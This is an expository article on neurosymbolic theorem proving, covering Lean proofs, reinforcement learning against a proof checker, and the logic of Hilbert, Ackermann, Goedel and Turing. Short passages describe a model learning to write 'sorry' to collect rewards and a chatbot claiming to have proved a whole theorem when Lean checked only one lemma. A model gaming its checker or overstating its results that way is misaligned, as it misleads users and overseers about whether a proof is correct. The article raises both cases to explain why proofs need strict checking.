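# Neurosymbolic theorem proving in pure mathematics, from Hilbert and Ackermann's formal logic to AI proofs in Lean

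## Formal proofs, neural networks and what a neurosymbolic prover combines

A neurosymbolic theorem prover is a computer system that proves mathematical theorems by combining a learned model with a symbolic system. The learned model, now usually a language model of the kind behind chatbots, proposes proof steps or whole proofs. The symbolic system uses fixed rules to deduce consequences or check the proposals. The two can work together because a proof can be written as a string of symbols whose correctness can be decided by a rule, without a reader's judgement. David Hilbert and his school in Göttingen worked out how to do this between 1917 and 1928, before the computer was invented. Most published proofs are still natural-language proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose and judged by competent readers.

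### One theorem in prose and in Lean

The sum of two even numbers is even, and the prose proof is short. Let $x$ and $y$ be even integers. By the definition of even, there are integers $k$ and $p$ with $x = 2k$ and $y = 2p$. Then $x + y = 2k + 2p = 2(k + p)$, and since $k + p$ is an integer, $x + y$ is even. An annotated classroom version, *sum of two evens is even*, spells out details that a practised reader supplies without noticing. The letters $k$ and $p$ have to differ because the definition gives a separate number for each of $x$ and $y$, and we have to check that $k + p$ is an integer. The number of such gaps a prose proof may leave depends on the reader.

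A formal proof is a finite sequence or tree of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a stated rule. The language, axioms and rules make up a formal system, and a machine can check whether a given sequence or tree is a proof in that system.

Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. Lean, the one most mathematicians use, is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Lean version below adapts an example from ZIB's beginner's tutorial *tech getting started* (2024), with different names and a shorter proof.

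```lean
theorem two_evens_sum (a b : ℤ)
    (ea : Even a) (eb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ea
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := eb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces integers `a` and `b`, gives the names `ea` and `eb` to the assumptions that they are even, and puts the conclusion after the last colon. Everything after `by` is the proof. A completely different proof would still prove the same theorem, but a small change to the statement gives a different theorem, which may be trivial or false.

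The statement also depends on a definition that it does not show. `Even` comes from Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics for Lean, where `Even a` means that $a = r + r$ for some $r$. Lean's own textbook proves the theorem with a separate definition, `IsEven`, which means that $a = 2b$ for some $b$. The two definitions are equivalent for integers, but they are different formulas, and getting from one to the other requires a (very short) proof. So anyone who wants to know what a Lean theorem asserts has to read its definitions, including the ones those definitions rely on. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, but people have to judge whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it matches what the mathematician had in mind.

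Each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that reduces the current goal to simpler goals or closes it. Lean shows the goal at every point, starting with `⊢ Even (a + b)` under the list of assumptions. The two `obtain` lines extract integers `s` and `t` from the assumptions, with $a = s + s$ and $b = t + t$. Then `use s + t` gives $s + t$ as the number whose double is $a + b$, which turns the goal into the equation $a + b = (s + t) + (s + t)$. The `rw` line rewrites $a$ and $b$ in terms of $s$ and $t$. Finally, `ring`, a tactic for identities that follow from the ordinary laws of algebra, proves the resulting equation. The proof needs no line showing that $s + t$ is an integer, because every expression in Lean has a type, and the sum of two expressions of type `ℤ` has type `ℤ`.

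The tactics build a single object in the background, the proof term, and this term is what establishes the theorem. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. A proof that some $x$ has a property is a pair consisting of a particular value and a proof that this value has the property. A proof that every $x$ has the property is a function that turns any given $x$ into a proof for that $x$. The term for the theorem above is therefore a function that takes $a$, $b$ and the two evenness proofs and returns the number $s + t$ together with a proof of the equation.

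Lean then passes this term to its kernel, a small program that checks whether the term has the type the statement requires. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to the library that later proofs can cite; if not, the user gets an error. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, treats tactics as untrusted code, however complicated they are, because they only produce terms for the kernel to check. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that writes tactics, so a user has to trust the kernel but not the network.

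According to Lean's reference manual, one aim of the project has been to keep the kernel small enough for others to reimplement. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one such reimplementation, a second complete checker that can verify all of Mathlib and runs between 20% and 50% slower than the original. If both check a proof, a bug in one would have to recur in the other to go unnoticed.

Lean allows one way to leave out a proof, which is to write `sorry` in its place. It then accepts the file with a warning. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* points out that `sorry` is itself a term, and that the command `#print axioms` reveals whether a theorem depends on it.

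Mathlib matters about as much as Lean does. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. Without it, every proof would have to start by defining basic concepts such as evenness. ZIB shows that the search command `exact?` finds a one-line proof of the theorem above from Mathlib's existing lemmas. The kernel accepts this proof, although it is nearly unreadable.

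### What a language model does, and what a checker's yes is worth

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which training sets through many small corrections. A language model is a neural network for text, and it does only one thing, as Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress: it predicts the probability of the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write a text, the system picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer $y$, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that answer with probability

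$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Lean code is text, so a model trained on enough of it can write tactics. The formula for the model's output probabilities has no term for truth, so a wrong proof that resembles many right ones can be rated highly probable. Tran and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that such models were unreliable at formal reasoning. That conclusion now understates their ability. In February 2026, Taylor began using language models to formalize research papers in Lean, and within a month he had formalized two joint papers. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they still can't guarantee that a proof is correct, and their wrong proofs look no different from their right ones.

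Training on existing text teaches a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning trains it on results instead. The model writes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and the training procedure shifts $\theta$ so that attempts with high reward become more probable. For formal proofs the checker can do the scoring. Let $x$ be a theorem statement, and let $R(x, y)$ be 1 if Lean accepts $y$ as a proof of it and 0 otherwise. Training then tries to increase

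$$J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x, y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is simply the probability that an attempt passes. Suppose the model writes a hundred proofs of the theorem about even numbers and seven pass. The update makes the tokens of those seven more likely in similar situations. No mathematician has to grade anything, so the process can run over millions of statements.

A yes-or-no reward gives the model little information. If all hundred attempts fail, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem, however close one attempt came. Trainers therefore need statements that are hard for the model but within its reach. They also need strict criteria for accepting a proof. Because `sorry` triggers only a warning, rewarding every file that compiles without an error would teach the model to write `sorry`. Lean's official advice on validating proofs is to protect against mistakes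 in honest attempts, with additional steps that may be needed for possibly malicious ones. A model under strong pressure to collect rewards has no intention to deceive, but it is sensible to check its output with the stricter procedure.

### Three ways to join the parts

As the term applies to theorem provers, a neurosymbolic system has a learned neural part and a separate part that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. These systems differ in which part is in control.

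The symbolic part can do the proving itself. A deduction engine starts from the hypotheses and derives everything its rules allow. If the conclusion is not among the results, the model supplies something the rules would not have introduced, and the engine runs again with that addition. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a solver for olympiad geometry problems, works this way. For the theorem about even numbers, the model might contribute only the expression $s + t$.

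Alternatively, the model can propose one step at a time inside a search, as in DeepMind's AlphaProof. The model generates a tactic for the current goal, Lean executes it and returns the new goal, and a search procedure chooses which branch to pursue next. Suppose the model generates `use s` where the proof above has `use s + t`. Lean accepts the step because it is legal, but the remaining goal, $a + b = s + s$, holds only when $b$ is zero. The branch cannot lead to a proof, so the search has to backtrack. Lean guarantees that each step is legal but does not indicate whether it leads towards a proof, so the learned model has to provide that guidance.

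In the loosest arrangement, the model writes a complete proof, submits the file to Lean much as a programmer runs a compiler, reads the error messages and revises the proof. Lean, the symbolic part, is then a tool that the model may or may not call.

A bad suggestion wastes time under any of these arrangements, but it cannot lead to a proof of a false theorem if the rules are sound. With a tool-calling model, this protection covers only what the model submits. For example, a chatbot can check a lemma in Lean and then claim to have proved the full theorem in its closing paragraph, which Lean's kernel does not check.

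### Is a chatbot that calls Lean neurosymbolic?

Researchers disagree about what "neurosymbolic" covers. The computer scientist Henry Kautz presented the best-known taxonomy in 2020, with six types. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes them roughly as follows.

| Type | How the parts relate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary deep learning with symbols as input and output | Machine translation |
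| 2 | A neural network loosely coupled to a symbolic problem solver | The Go program AlphaGo, with its tree search |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system with complementary tasks exchange inputs and outputs | DeepProbLog, which links networks to logic programs |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge goes into the network's training set | Networks that learn symbolic mathematics from examples |
| 5 | A logical rule acts as a soft constraint on the network during training | Logic Tensor Networks |
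| 6 | Symbolic reasoning happens inside the neural engine | No full system for combinatorial reasoning as of 2020 |

In this classification, a chatbot alone is Type 1, though d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that some may find it a stretch to call such systems neurosymbolic. A chatbot with access to Lean comes closest to Type 3. A tactic search like AlphaProof's looks more like Type 2.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb themselves want more than a connection between two programs. They focus on research that integrates neural learning and logical reasoning "in a principled way", for instance by translating logical rules into a network's weights with a proof that the translation is correct. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, start from this stricter reading and turn it into mathematics. Their definition has a logical formula $\varphi$, a set $\Omega$ of interpretations $\omega$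 (each an assignment of values to the formula's symbols), a logic function $l$ that picks out the interpretations of interest, and a belief function $b_\theta$, typically a neural network, that weights them. Neurosymbolic inference is then the computation of

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_{\Omega} l(\varphi, \omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi, \omega)\, dm(\omega),$$

where $m$ measures the size of sets of interpretations; with finitely many interpretations the integral is an ordinary sum.

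Their running example is the rule that a person is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. A network looks at a camera image from a mathematics department and outputs a probability for each of happiness, coffee and publication. These three yes-or-no symbols have eight interpretations, and the only one that breaks the rule is a happy person with neither coffee nor publication. If the three were independent, with probabilities of, say, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, that case would have probability $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and the rule would hold with probability 0.76.

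De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that fit the definition, and none of them pairs a language model with a proof assistant. One can stretch the formula to cover the pair. Let $\omega$ range over candidate proof texts, let $l$ be 1 when the kernel accepts the text, and let $b_\theta$ be the model's probability of writing it. The formula then equals $J(\theta)$, the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise. In the definition, though, an interpretation is a way the world might be, not a piece of code. Using a prover also doesn't require the total, since a single accepted proof is enough. De Smet and De Raedt do allow procedural rather than strictly logical semantics, and concede that this opens a debate about what makes a system really symbolic.

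Most other writers count a language model paired with a proof assistant as neurosymbolic, classing it as a hybrid system. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, gives a language model whose outputs go to a proof assistant as an example of a hybrid, but denies that having symbols at the input and output is enough by itself. Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, sort hybrids by whether each part mainly learns or mainly reasons, and put neural theorem proving in the same category as language models that call theorem provers. Kautz's University of Virginia research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, goes further and describes the whole subject as giving language models formal reasoning tools.

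*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) uses a still broader definition that includes language models that run code. A footnote leaves open whether a Python interpreter counts as symbolic in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Lean is easier to classify than Python, which executes whatever instructions it receives. Lean's kernel applies the inference rules of a stated logic, and that is symbolic reasoning by any definition.

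A chatbot that uses Lean is therefore a hybrid, but the case for calling it an integrated system is weak. A theorem proved this way is evidence for pairing a strong model with a strict checker. It is little evidence for the older programme of building logic into the network, because this network may contain no logic that anyone put there. The system is also a hybrid only while it uses Lean. When the same model writes a prose proof without Lean, it is an ordinary neural network, even if it gained its skill from a million Lean checks during training.

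## The formal logic that Hilbert and Ackermann set out in 1928

Lean's kernel can check a proof only because its designers wrote down exactly what counts as a formula, an axiom and a step. Lean's logic is recent and rich, but David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann followed the same plan in *Grundzüge der theoretischen Logik* (1928), later translated as *Principles of Mathematical Logic*. In *First-Order Logic Revisited*, Hendricks, Neuhaus and colleagues (2004) regard this short textbook as the starting point of modern mathematical logic. Much of its content was already ten years old in 1928, and the project behind it was older.

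### From Frege and Russell to Göttingen

In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a formal language with symbols for "all" and "not", and he later tried to derive arithmetic from logic in a similar system. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that the later system was contradictory. It allowed Frege to form the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead then attempted the derivation again in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), with restrictions that block such sets.

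Hilbert came to logic from geometry. In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), he treated "point" and "line" as words with no fixed meaning, constrained only by the axioms. Corresponding with Frege about this method convinced him that he needed to clarify his notions of axiom, definition and proof, as Zach recounts in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*. Hilbert's first attempt at a logical system, in lectures of 1905, followed the older algebra of logic and was poorly suited to this task. *Principia* offered a better system, and from 1914 his student Heinrich Behmann and others in Göttingen studied it closely.

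In 1917 Hilbert took on the mathematician Paul Bernays as his assistant, and that winter he lectured at Göttingen on the principles of mathematics. The typescript that Bernays prepared contains a calculus modelled on *Principia*. As Zach (1999) points out in *Completeness Before Post*, it adds a rule for replacing variables with longer expressions. Whitehead and Russell made such replacements constantly but never stated a rule that allowed them. A human reader hardly notices the omission, but it matters a great deal for mechanical checking, because a program with only the stated rules of *Principia* would get stuck at the first substitution.

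It is unclear how much of the typescript is Hilbert's own work. Zach compared it with the shorthand notes Bernays took during the lectures. The last 117 pages, almost half the typescript, correspond to just three two-hour lectures, and the notes contain no part of the proofs that the propositional calculus is consistent and complete. Zach infers that Bernays probably worked out the main results between February and May 1918, while writing up the course. The evidence for this is circumstantial, though Bernays's own recollections support it.

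The textbook grew out of lectures Hilbert gave between 1917 and 1922, according to *Gödel's Notre Dame Course* (2016). Ackermann, who had written his dissertation under Hilbert in 1924, turned the material into a book and added results of his own.

### The axioms and a proof in five lines

In the propositional calculus, the variables $X, Y, Z$ stand for whole statements. A formula is either a variable or something we build from formulas with $\lnot$ (not) and $\lor$ (or, including the case where both hold). The arrow is an abbreviation: $X \to Y$ stands for $\lnot X \lor Y$. "If it rains, the street is wet" thus amounts to "it does not rain or the street is wet". There are four axioms:

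1. $X \lor X \to X$
2. $X \to X \lor Y$
3. $X \lor Y \to Y \lor X$
4. $(X \to Y) \to (Z \lor X \to Z \lor Y)$

The lectures of 1917–18 had a fifth axiom, for regrouping three alternatives, which Bernays derived from the others. The system also has two rules. Substitution lets us replace a variable with any formula, provided we do so wherever that variable occurs. Detachment lets us pass from $A$ and $A \to B$ to $B$. The introduction to *Principiile Logicii Matematice* (Hilbert and Ackermann, 2024), a Romanian translation of the book's second edition, describes the system as essentially that of *Principia*.

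The calculus has no axiom that every statement implies itself, so $X \to X$ needs a proof:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(X \lor X \to X) \to ((X \to X \lor X) \to (X \to X))$ | Axiom 4, with $X \lor X$ for $X$, $X$ for $Y$ and $\lnot X$ for $Z$ |
| 2 | $X \lor X \to X$ | Axiom 1 |
| 3 | $(X \to X \lor X) \to (X \to X)$ | Detachment, from lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | $X \to X \lor X$ | Axiom 2, with $X$ for $Y$ |
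| 5 | $X \to X$ | Detachment, from lines 4 and 3 |

The substitution produces $\lnot X \lor (X \lor X)$ and $\lnot X \lor X$, which line 1 abbreviates as $X \to X \lor X$ and $X \to X$, so the line looks unlike the fourth axiom. With a negated formula in place of $Z$, the fourth axiom can be used to chain implications, and the proof goes from $X$ to $X \lor X$ and back to $X$.

To check these lines, we only have to compare strings of symbols. Finding them is harder, because the rules allow infinitely many substitutions into axiom 4 and nothing in the rules shows that this one is useful.

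The propositional calculus cannot express "every number has a successor", because it never looks inside a statement. For that Hilbert and Ackermann have a larger system, which they called the restricted function calculus and logicians now call first-order logic. It adds variables $x, y$ for individuals, letters $F, G$ for properties and relations, and the quantifiers $\forall$ (for all) and $\exists$ (there is). "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over individuals and not over properties. In today's notation there are two more axioms,

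$$\forall x\, F(x) \to F(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(y) \to \exists x\, F(x),$$

and two more rules of inference. If $A \to B(x)$ is derivable and $x$ does not occur free in $A$ (that is, outside the scope of a quantifier for $x$), then $A \to \forall x\, B(x)$ is derivable. Under the same condition, $B(x) \to A$ yields $\exists x\, B(x) \to A$. Substitution now covers individuals and properties too, and we may rename the variable that a quantifier governs.

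Chaining the two new axioms, as in the table, gives $\forall x\, F(x) \to \exists x\, F(x)$. So the calculus presupposes that at least one individual exists.

Without the condition on $x$, $F(x) \to F(x)$ would yield $F(x) \to \forall x\, F(x)$, and anything true of one individual would be true of all. Substitution needs similar care. If we replace $F$ in the axiom $\forall x\, F(x) \to F(y)$ with "is smaller than some $y$", we get the, statement that if every number is smaller than some number, then some number is smaller than itself. This happens because the quantifier in "some $y$" binds the $y$ that was free in the axiom.

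Hilbert and Ackermann did not get all of this right at first. In *Hilbert and Ackermann on Logic*, his review of the 1938 second edition, Rosser reports that they had revised the deduction rules of first-order logic to remove inaccuracies. Pager (2014), in *An emendation of the axiom system of Hilbert and Ackermann*, credits the book with the first standard formulation of the calculus and, as the title indicates, proposes a further repair. A machine would apply a faulty rule as printed, without the corrections that a reader who understands the formulas makes automatically.

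### What the Göttingen school asked about the calculus

In Göttingen, Hilbert and his colleagues studied the formal system itself mathematically and asked precise questions about it. Several of these questions involve universal validity. A propositional formula is universally valid if it is true whatever statements replace its variables. A first-order formula is universally valid if it is true in every non-empty domain of individuals, under every interpretation of its letters.

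| Property | Exact question | Propositional calculus | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is it impossible to derive both a formula and its negation? | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Is every axiom underivable from the rest? | Yes | Yes, with a proof in the 1938 edition |
| Completeness | Is every universally valid formula derivable? | Yes | Open in 1928; Gödel proved it in 1929 |
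| Completeness in the strong sense | Does adding any underivable formula as an axiom cause a contradiction? | Yes | No |
| Decidability | Can one procedure determine, for every formula, whether it is universally valid? | Yes | Open in 1928; Church and Turing ruled it out in 1935–36 |

The consistency proof for the propositional calculus needs only the numbers 0 and 1. Each variable takes one of these values, $X \lor Y$ stands for the product $X \cdot Y$, and $\lnot X$ stands for $1 - X$. Then $X \to Y$ has the value $(1 - X) \cdot Y$. The first axiom becomes $(1 - X \cdot X) \cdot X$, which is 0 whether $X$ is 0 or 1, and the other three axioms are also always 0. Substitution preserves this property. So does detachment, because if $A$ is 0 and $(1 - A) \cdot B$ is 0, then $B$ is 0. Every derivable formula therefore has the value 0 and its negation has the value 1, so the two cannot both be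 derivable.

The completeness argument in the 1917–18 typescript uses a normal form. The calculus lets us transform any formula into a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins variables and negated variables with "or". A clause that contains both a variable and its negation, such as $X \lor Y \lor \lnot X$, is always true and easy to derive. We can make any other clause false by choosing suitable values for its variables. So a formula is universally valid exactly when every clause in its normal form contains such a pair, and in that case it is derivable. This also settles decidability, since we can put any formula into normal form and look for the pairs. Bernays observed in 1918 that the calculus "can be completely trivialized".

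The strong sense of completeness follows by substitution. Suppose we add the underivable formula $X \to Y$, which is $\lnot X \lor Y$, to the axioms. Substituting $\lnot Z$ for $X$ and $Z$ for $Y$ gives $\lnot\lnot Z \lor Z$, from which $Z$ follows. Since $Z$ can be any formula, every formula is now derivable, including contradictions.

Ackermann discovered that first-order logic behaves differently. Franks, in *David Hilbert's contributions to logical theory*, reconstructs the argument with the formula

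$$\exists x\, F(x) \to \forall x\, F(x),$$

which means that if anything has the property $F$, everything has it. This is false when one of two individuals has the property and the other lacks it, so it is not derivable. It is true, however, in a domain with only one individual. All the axioms are true there as well, and the rules lead only to further truths, so adding the formula cannot produce a contradiction. First-order logic leaves open how many things there are, which is what we should want from a logic.

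Since the rules were not complete in the strong sense, the remaining question was whether they could prove every universally valid formula. In 1928, Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that the evidence for completeness had so far come only "through experiment". Logicians had kept finding that the rules were enough, but had no proof that they always would be.

### Behmann's game of chess

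The decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, seems to have got its name from Behmann. He lectured on it to the Göttingen Mathematical Society in May 1921, and Mancosu and Zach (2015) published the text with a partial translation in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 Lecture on the Decision Problem*. Behmann contrasted proving a theorem with solving a cubic equation. We know in advance that we can solve the equation and how to do it, but when proving a theorem we know neither and have to wait for a lucky idea.

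Formal logic does not remove this difficulty, as Behmann explained by comparing proof to chess. Starting from axioms, we write down new formulas that the rules permit, but the rules determine "only what one may do, and not what one should do". Behmann wanted rules that prescribed every step of the calculation, so that anyone could find out in finitely many steps, without thinking, whether a given statement was true. He suggested that a machine might one day carry out the calculation. Since he believed that logic could express every mathematical statement, he expected such a procedure to turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality".

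Behmann himself could do this for statements that involve only properties of single individuals, not relations between them. Hilbert and Bernays found a simpler method for such statements in their lectures of 1922–23, and Mancosu and Zach report that parts of the lecture notes went almost verbatim into the 1928 book. With $k$ properties there are only $2^k$ kinds of individual, since two individuals can differ only in which of the properties they have. So a formula that is false in some domain is also false in one with at most $2^k$ members, and we can check every domain up to that size. Ackermann's formula above has $k = 1$, and it first fails in a domain with two members.

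The method fails for formulas with relations, because some of them are false only in infinite domains. Given the usual laws for "smaller than", "every number is smaller than some number" requires infinitely many numbers. Logicians then made progress one class of formulas at a time. In 1928, Ackermann handled the class of formulas that have all their quantifiers at the front and only one $\forall$ among them.

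Within Hilbert's circle, John von Neumann doubted in 1927 that a general solution existed, because it would make mathematics trivial. This was an argument from incredulity, but he turned out to be right.

### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert pursued three different aims together: formalising mathematics, proving it consistent and finding a decision method. The name "Hilbert's programme" properly refers to the first two. Mathematicians were to write all of mathematics in formal systems, and then prove that these systems contain no contradiction, using only reasoning that no critic could doubt.

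Hilbert at first hoped that *Principia* had made a consistency proof unnecessary by reducing mathematics to logic. Zach (2001) shows in *The Practice of Finitism* that Hilbert had given up this hope by 1920. Russell's system depended on an axiom of reducibility, roughly that every property defined by reference to all properties is equivalent to one defined without such a reference. Hilbert could not accept this as a law of logic, and if the axioms were assumptions instead, someone still had to prove them consistent.

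In *Die Grundlagen der Mathematik*, a lecture he gave in Hamburg in July 1927, Hilbert explained what the proof would have to look like. We can verify an equation between particular numbers, such as $3 + 7 = 7 + 3$, by looking at the signs. Hilbert called such statements "real". We can't verify the formula $a + 1 = 1 + a$ for arbitrary $a$ this way, because nobody can check every number. Hilbert treated it as an "ideal" statement, a string of symbols without a meaning of its own, which we add so that the usual laws of logic hold everywhere. Mathematicians had introduced negative numbers in the same way. The only condition is that the additions must not lead to contradictions.

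A contradiction allows us to derive anything, including $0 \neq 0$, so to prove consistency it is enough to show that no formal proof ends with $0 \neq 0$. A formal proof is a finite arrangement of signs that we can survey from beginning to end. Hilbert compared the task with proving that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, where we show that no pair of numerals satisfies $a^2 = 2b^2$. In a consistency proof, we show that no arrangement of formulas follows the rules and ends with $0 \neq 0$. Hilbert called this kind of reasoning "finitary" because it deals with concrete signs and does not appeal to infinite collections.

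He also explained why a consistency proof would be useful. Suppose someone used ideal statements to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^p + b^p = c^p$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $p > 2$. If there were a counterexample, its arithmetic would be a formal proof of the equation for those numbers, which would contradict the theorem. A finitary proof of consistency rules this out, so the theorem holds for every choice of numbers, even if we consider the ideal statements meaningless.

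In his 1924 dissertation, Ackermann tried to prove the consistency of a version of analysis, the theory of real numbers and functions, but his proof contained an error. Von Neumann gave a corrected proof for a system without the axiom of induction. Hilbert nevertheless announced in Hamburg that, thanks to Ackermann's improved method, the proof for ordinary analysis lacked only a purely mathematical argument that a certain procedure terminates. No one ever supplied the argument in that form, and Gödel's theorems of 1931 explain why. Bernays, in *Logical Calculus*, later judged that the method had been more successful in logic than for the purpose Hilbert intended.

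The failure of the consistency programme does not affect formalisation. We can write and check a derivation of $X \to X$ without a decision method and without knowing whether the system is consistent, although the result would be worthless if the system were inconsistent. Lean depends only on formalisation and on mathematicians' ordinary confidence that its axioms are consistent.

### The objection that mathematics is not a game

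Henri Poincaré had attacked Hilbert's early sketch of the programme in 1906. Mathematical induction concludes that every natural number has a property if 0 has it and $n + 1$ has it whenever $n$ does. Poincaré considered this inference a basic power of the mind rather than one rule among others. He argued that any proof that induction is consistent would have to use induction, and would therefore be circular.

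Hilbert answered that Poincaré had confused the formal axiom of induction, which covers arbitrary properties of numbers, including ideal ones, with the concrete procedure by which we build up a row of signs and take it apart again. The consistency proof, he said, uses only the concrete procedure. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's who had joined his opponents, replied in the discussion that Poincaré had meant this concrete procedure. Hilbert's argument has to work for any proof, not just for one written on the blackboard, so it depends on the intuition of "one after another" from the start. Weyl seems to me to have the stronger argument.

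 Hilbert's distinction still left a real mathematical question, which was whether the weaker, concrete kind of induction is enough to justify the stronger one.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer objected to the whole conception. He held that a statement that something exists has content only if it comes with a construction of the thing. Hilbert's proofs often lack one. They rely on the law of excluded middle, by which either all numbers have a property or some number lacks it, even when the proof gives no way to find out which. Brouwer considered such theorems worthless and said that they made mathematics degenerate into a game.

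Hilbert accepted the word "game" for this manipulation of formulas and defended the practice. One of his own pure existence theorems had let him avoid long calculations by Weierstrass and Dedekind, and he thought it also showed why their results were true. He argued that physicists, too, derive consequences from their laws by manipulating formulas and can test only some of those consequences by experiment, so it is unreasonable to demand a separate meaning for every formula. He compared taking excluded middle away from mathematicians to forbidding a boxer to use his fists. Finally, he claimed that the rules of the game describe how our thinking actually proceeds.

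The examples show that existence proofs are useful, but Brouwer could admit this without granting them any meaning. The claim about thinking is weaker, because the rules do not determine which move to make, as Behmann had already pointed out in Göttingen. A mathematician who looks for the right substitution into axiom 4 is doing something the calculus does not describe. The two sides could still agree on whether a given sequence of formulas obeys Hilbert's rules without settling this. Brouwer could have checked the five lines above as well as anyone, and would have denied only that checking them was mathematics.

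## What logic proves about mechanical proof, and whether it keeps open problems hard

Behmann hoped for a procedure that would settle every mathematical statement without thought. That hope combines three very different tasks: checking a finished proof, finding a proof of a statement that has one, and deciding whether any given statement has a proof. Checking takes little computation in a calculus like Hilbert and Ackermann's. Between 1929 and 1936, logicians proved that a machine can always find a proof if one exists, given unlimited time, but that no machine can always tell whether one exists.

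### Blind search finds every proof

In his doctoral thesis of 1929, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem, which states that every universally valid formula of first-order logic has a formal proof. Hilbert and Ackermann had left this question open. Gödel showed that if a formula has no proof, one can construct an interpretation over the natural numbers that makes it false, so the formula is not universally valid.

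This gives a search method that needs no insight. A program lists all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof of a given formula. If the formula is valid, the program reaches a proof after finitely many steps, but the number of steps can be impractically large. The five-line proof of $X \to X$ is 53 symbols long, counting brackets and line breaks, and is written in an alphabet of nine symbols. There are more than $10^{50}$ strings up to that length, so at a billion strings a second, the search would take about $10^{34}$ years. A program that only applies the rules wastes less time, but the number of formulas it can derive also grows exponentially with the length of the derivation.

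If the formula is not valid, the search never stops, and a user who has waited a year can't tell whether to wait longer. A second search could run alongside it, looking through all finite domains for an interpretation that makes the formula false. One of the two searches always ends for Behmann's formulas about single individuals, but both run forever on a formula that is false only in infinite domains.

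Another idea is to fix a list of axioms $\Gamma$, say for arithmetic, and search at the same time for a proof of $\varphi$ and a proof of $\lnot\varphi$. The search always stops if $\Gamma$ proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Logicians also call such a list complete, which is confusing because Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem is about the rules of logic, not any particular axioms. In 1931 Gödel showed that the usual axioms for arithmetic are incomplete, and that adding more axioms does not help.

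### The incompleteness theorems

Take any consistent formal system whose axioms a program can list and which can carry out elementary arithmetic with addition and multiplication. The first incompleteness theorem is that its language contains a sentence $G$ that the system neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

The construction depends on proofs being mechanically checkable. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number. The relation "$x$ is the number of a proof of the formula with number $y$" then becomes a relation between numbers, $\mathrm{Proof}(x, y)$, which the system can confirm or refute by calculation for any particular $x$ and $y$. Gödel built a sentence $G$, with number $g$, for which the system proves

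$$G \leftrightarrow \forall x\, \lnot \mathrm{Proof}(x, g).$$

So $G$ amounts to the claim that $G$ has no proof. If the system proved $G$, some number $n$ would encode that proof. The system could then confirm $\mathrm{Proof}(n, g)$ by calculation and refute $G$, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove $G$, so $G$ is true. If the system refuted $G$, it would prove that some number encodes a proof of $G$ even though none of $0, 1, 2, \dots$ does, and Gödel's extra assumption rules this out.

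The second theorem comes from formalising the argument in the paragraph above. A system with ordinary induction can itself prove "if this system is consistent, then $G$". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove $G$, which it can't. So such a system cannot prove its own consistency even with all its methods, let alone with only the finitary reasoning that Hilbert had wanted to use.

Incompleteness does affect some famous problems. Hilbert put the continuum hypothesis, about the possible sizes of infinite sets, first on his list of open problems in 1900. Gödel proved that it can't be refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen later proved that it can't be proved from them either. This limit applies to mathematicians as well as machines.

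### Church and Turing's answer to the decision problem

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm decides which first-order formulas are valid. Turing's argument uses the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a program $H$ always answered this question correctly, we could write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own text as input. $D$ then runs forever if $p$ stops, and stops if $p$ runs forever. When run on its own text, $D$ stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

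To carry this over to logic, we translate programs into formulas. For a machine $M$ and an input $w$, let $A$ be a first-order description of the run. It uses relations such as "at time $t$, square $s$ carries the symbol $a$", records the starting position, and has one clause per instruction for how the situation at time $t$ determines the situation at time $t + 1$. Consider the formula

$$A \to \exists t\, \mathrm{Halt}(t).$$

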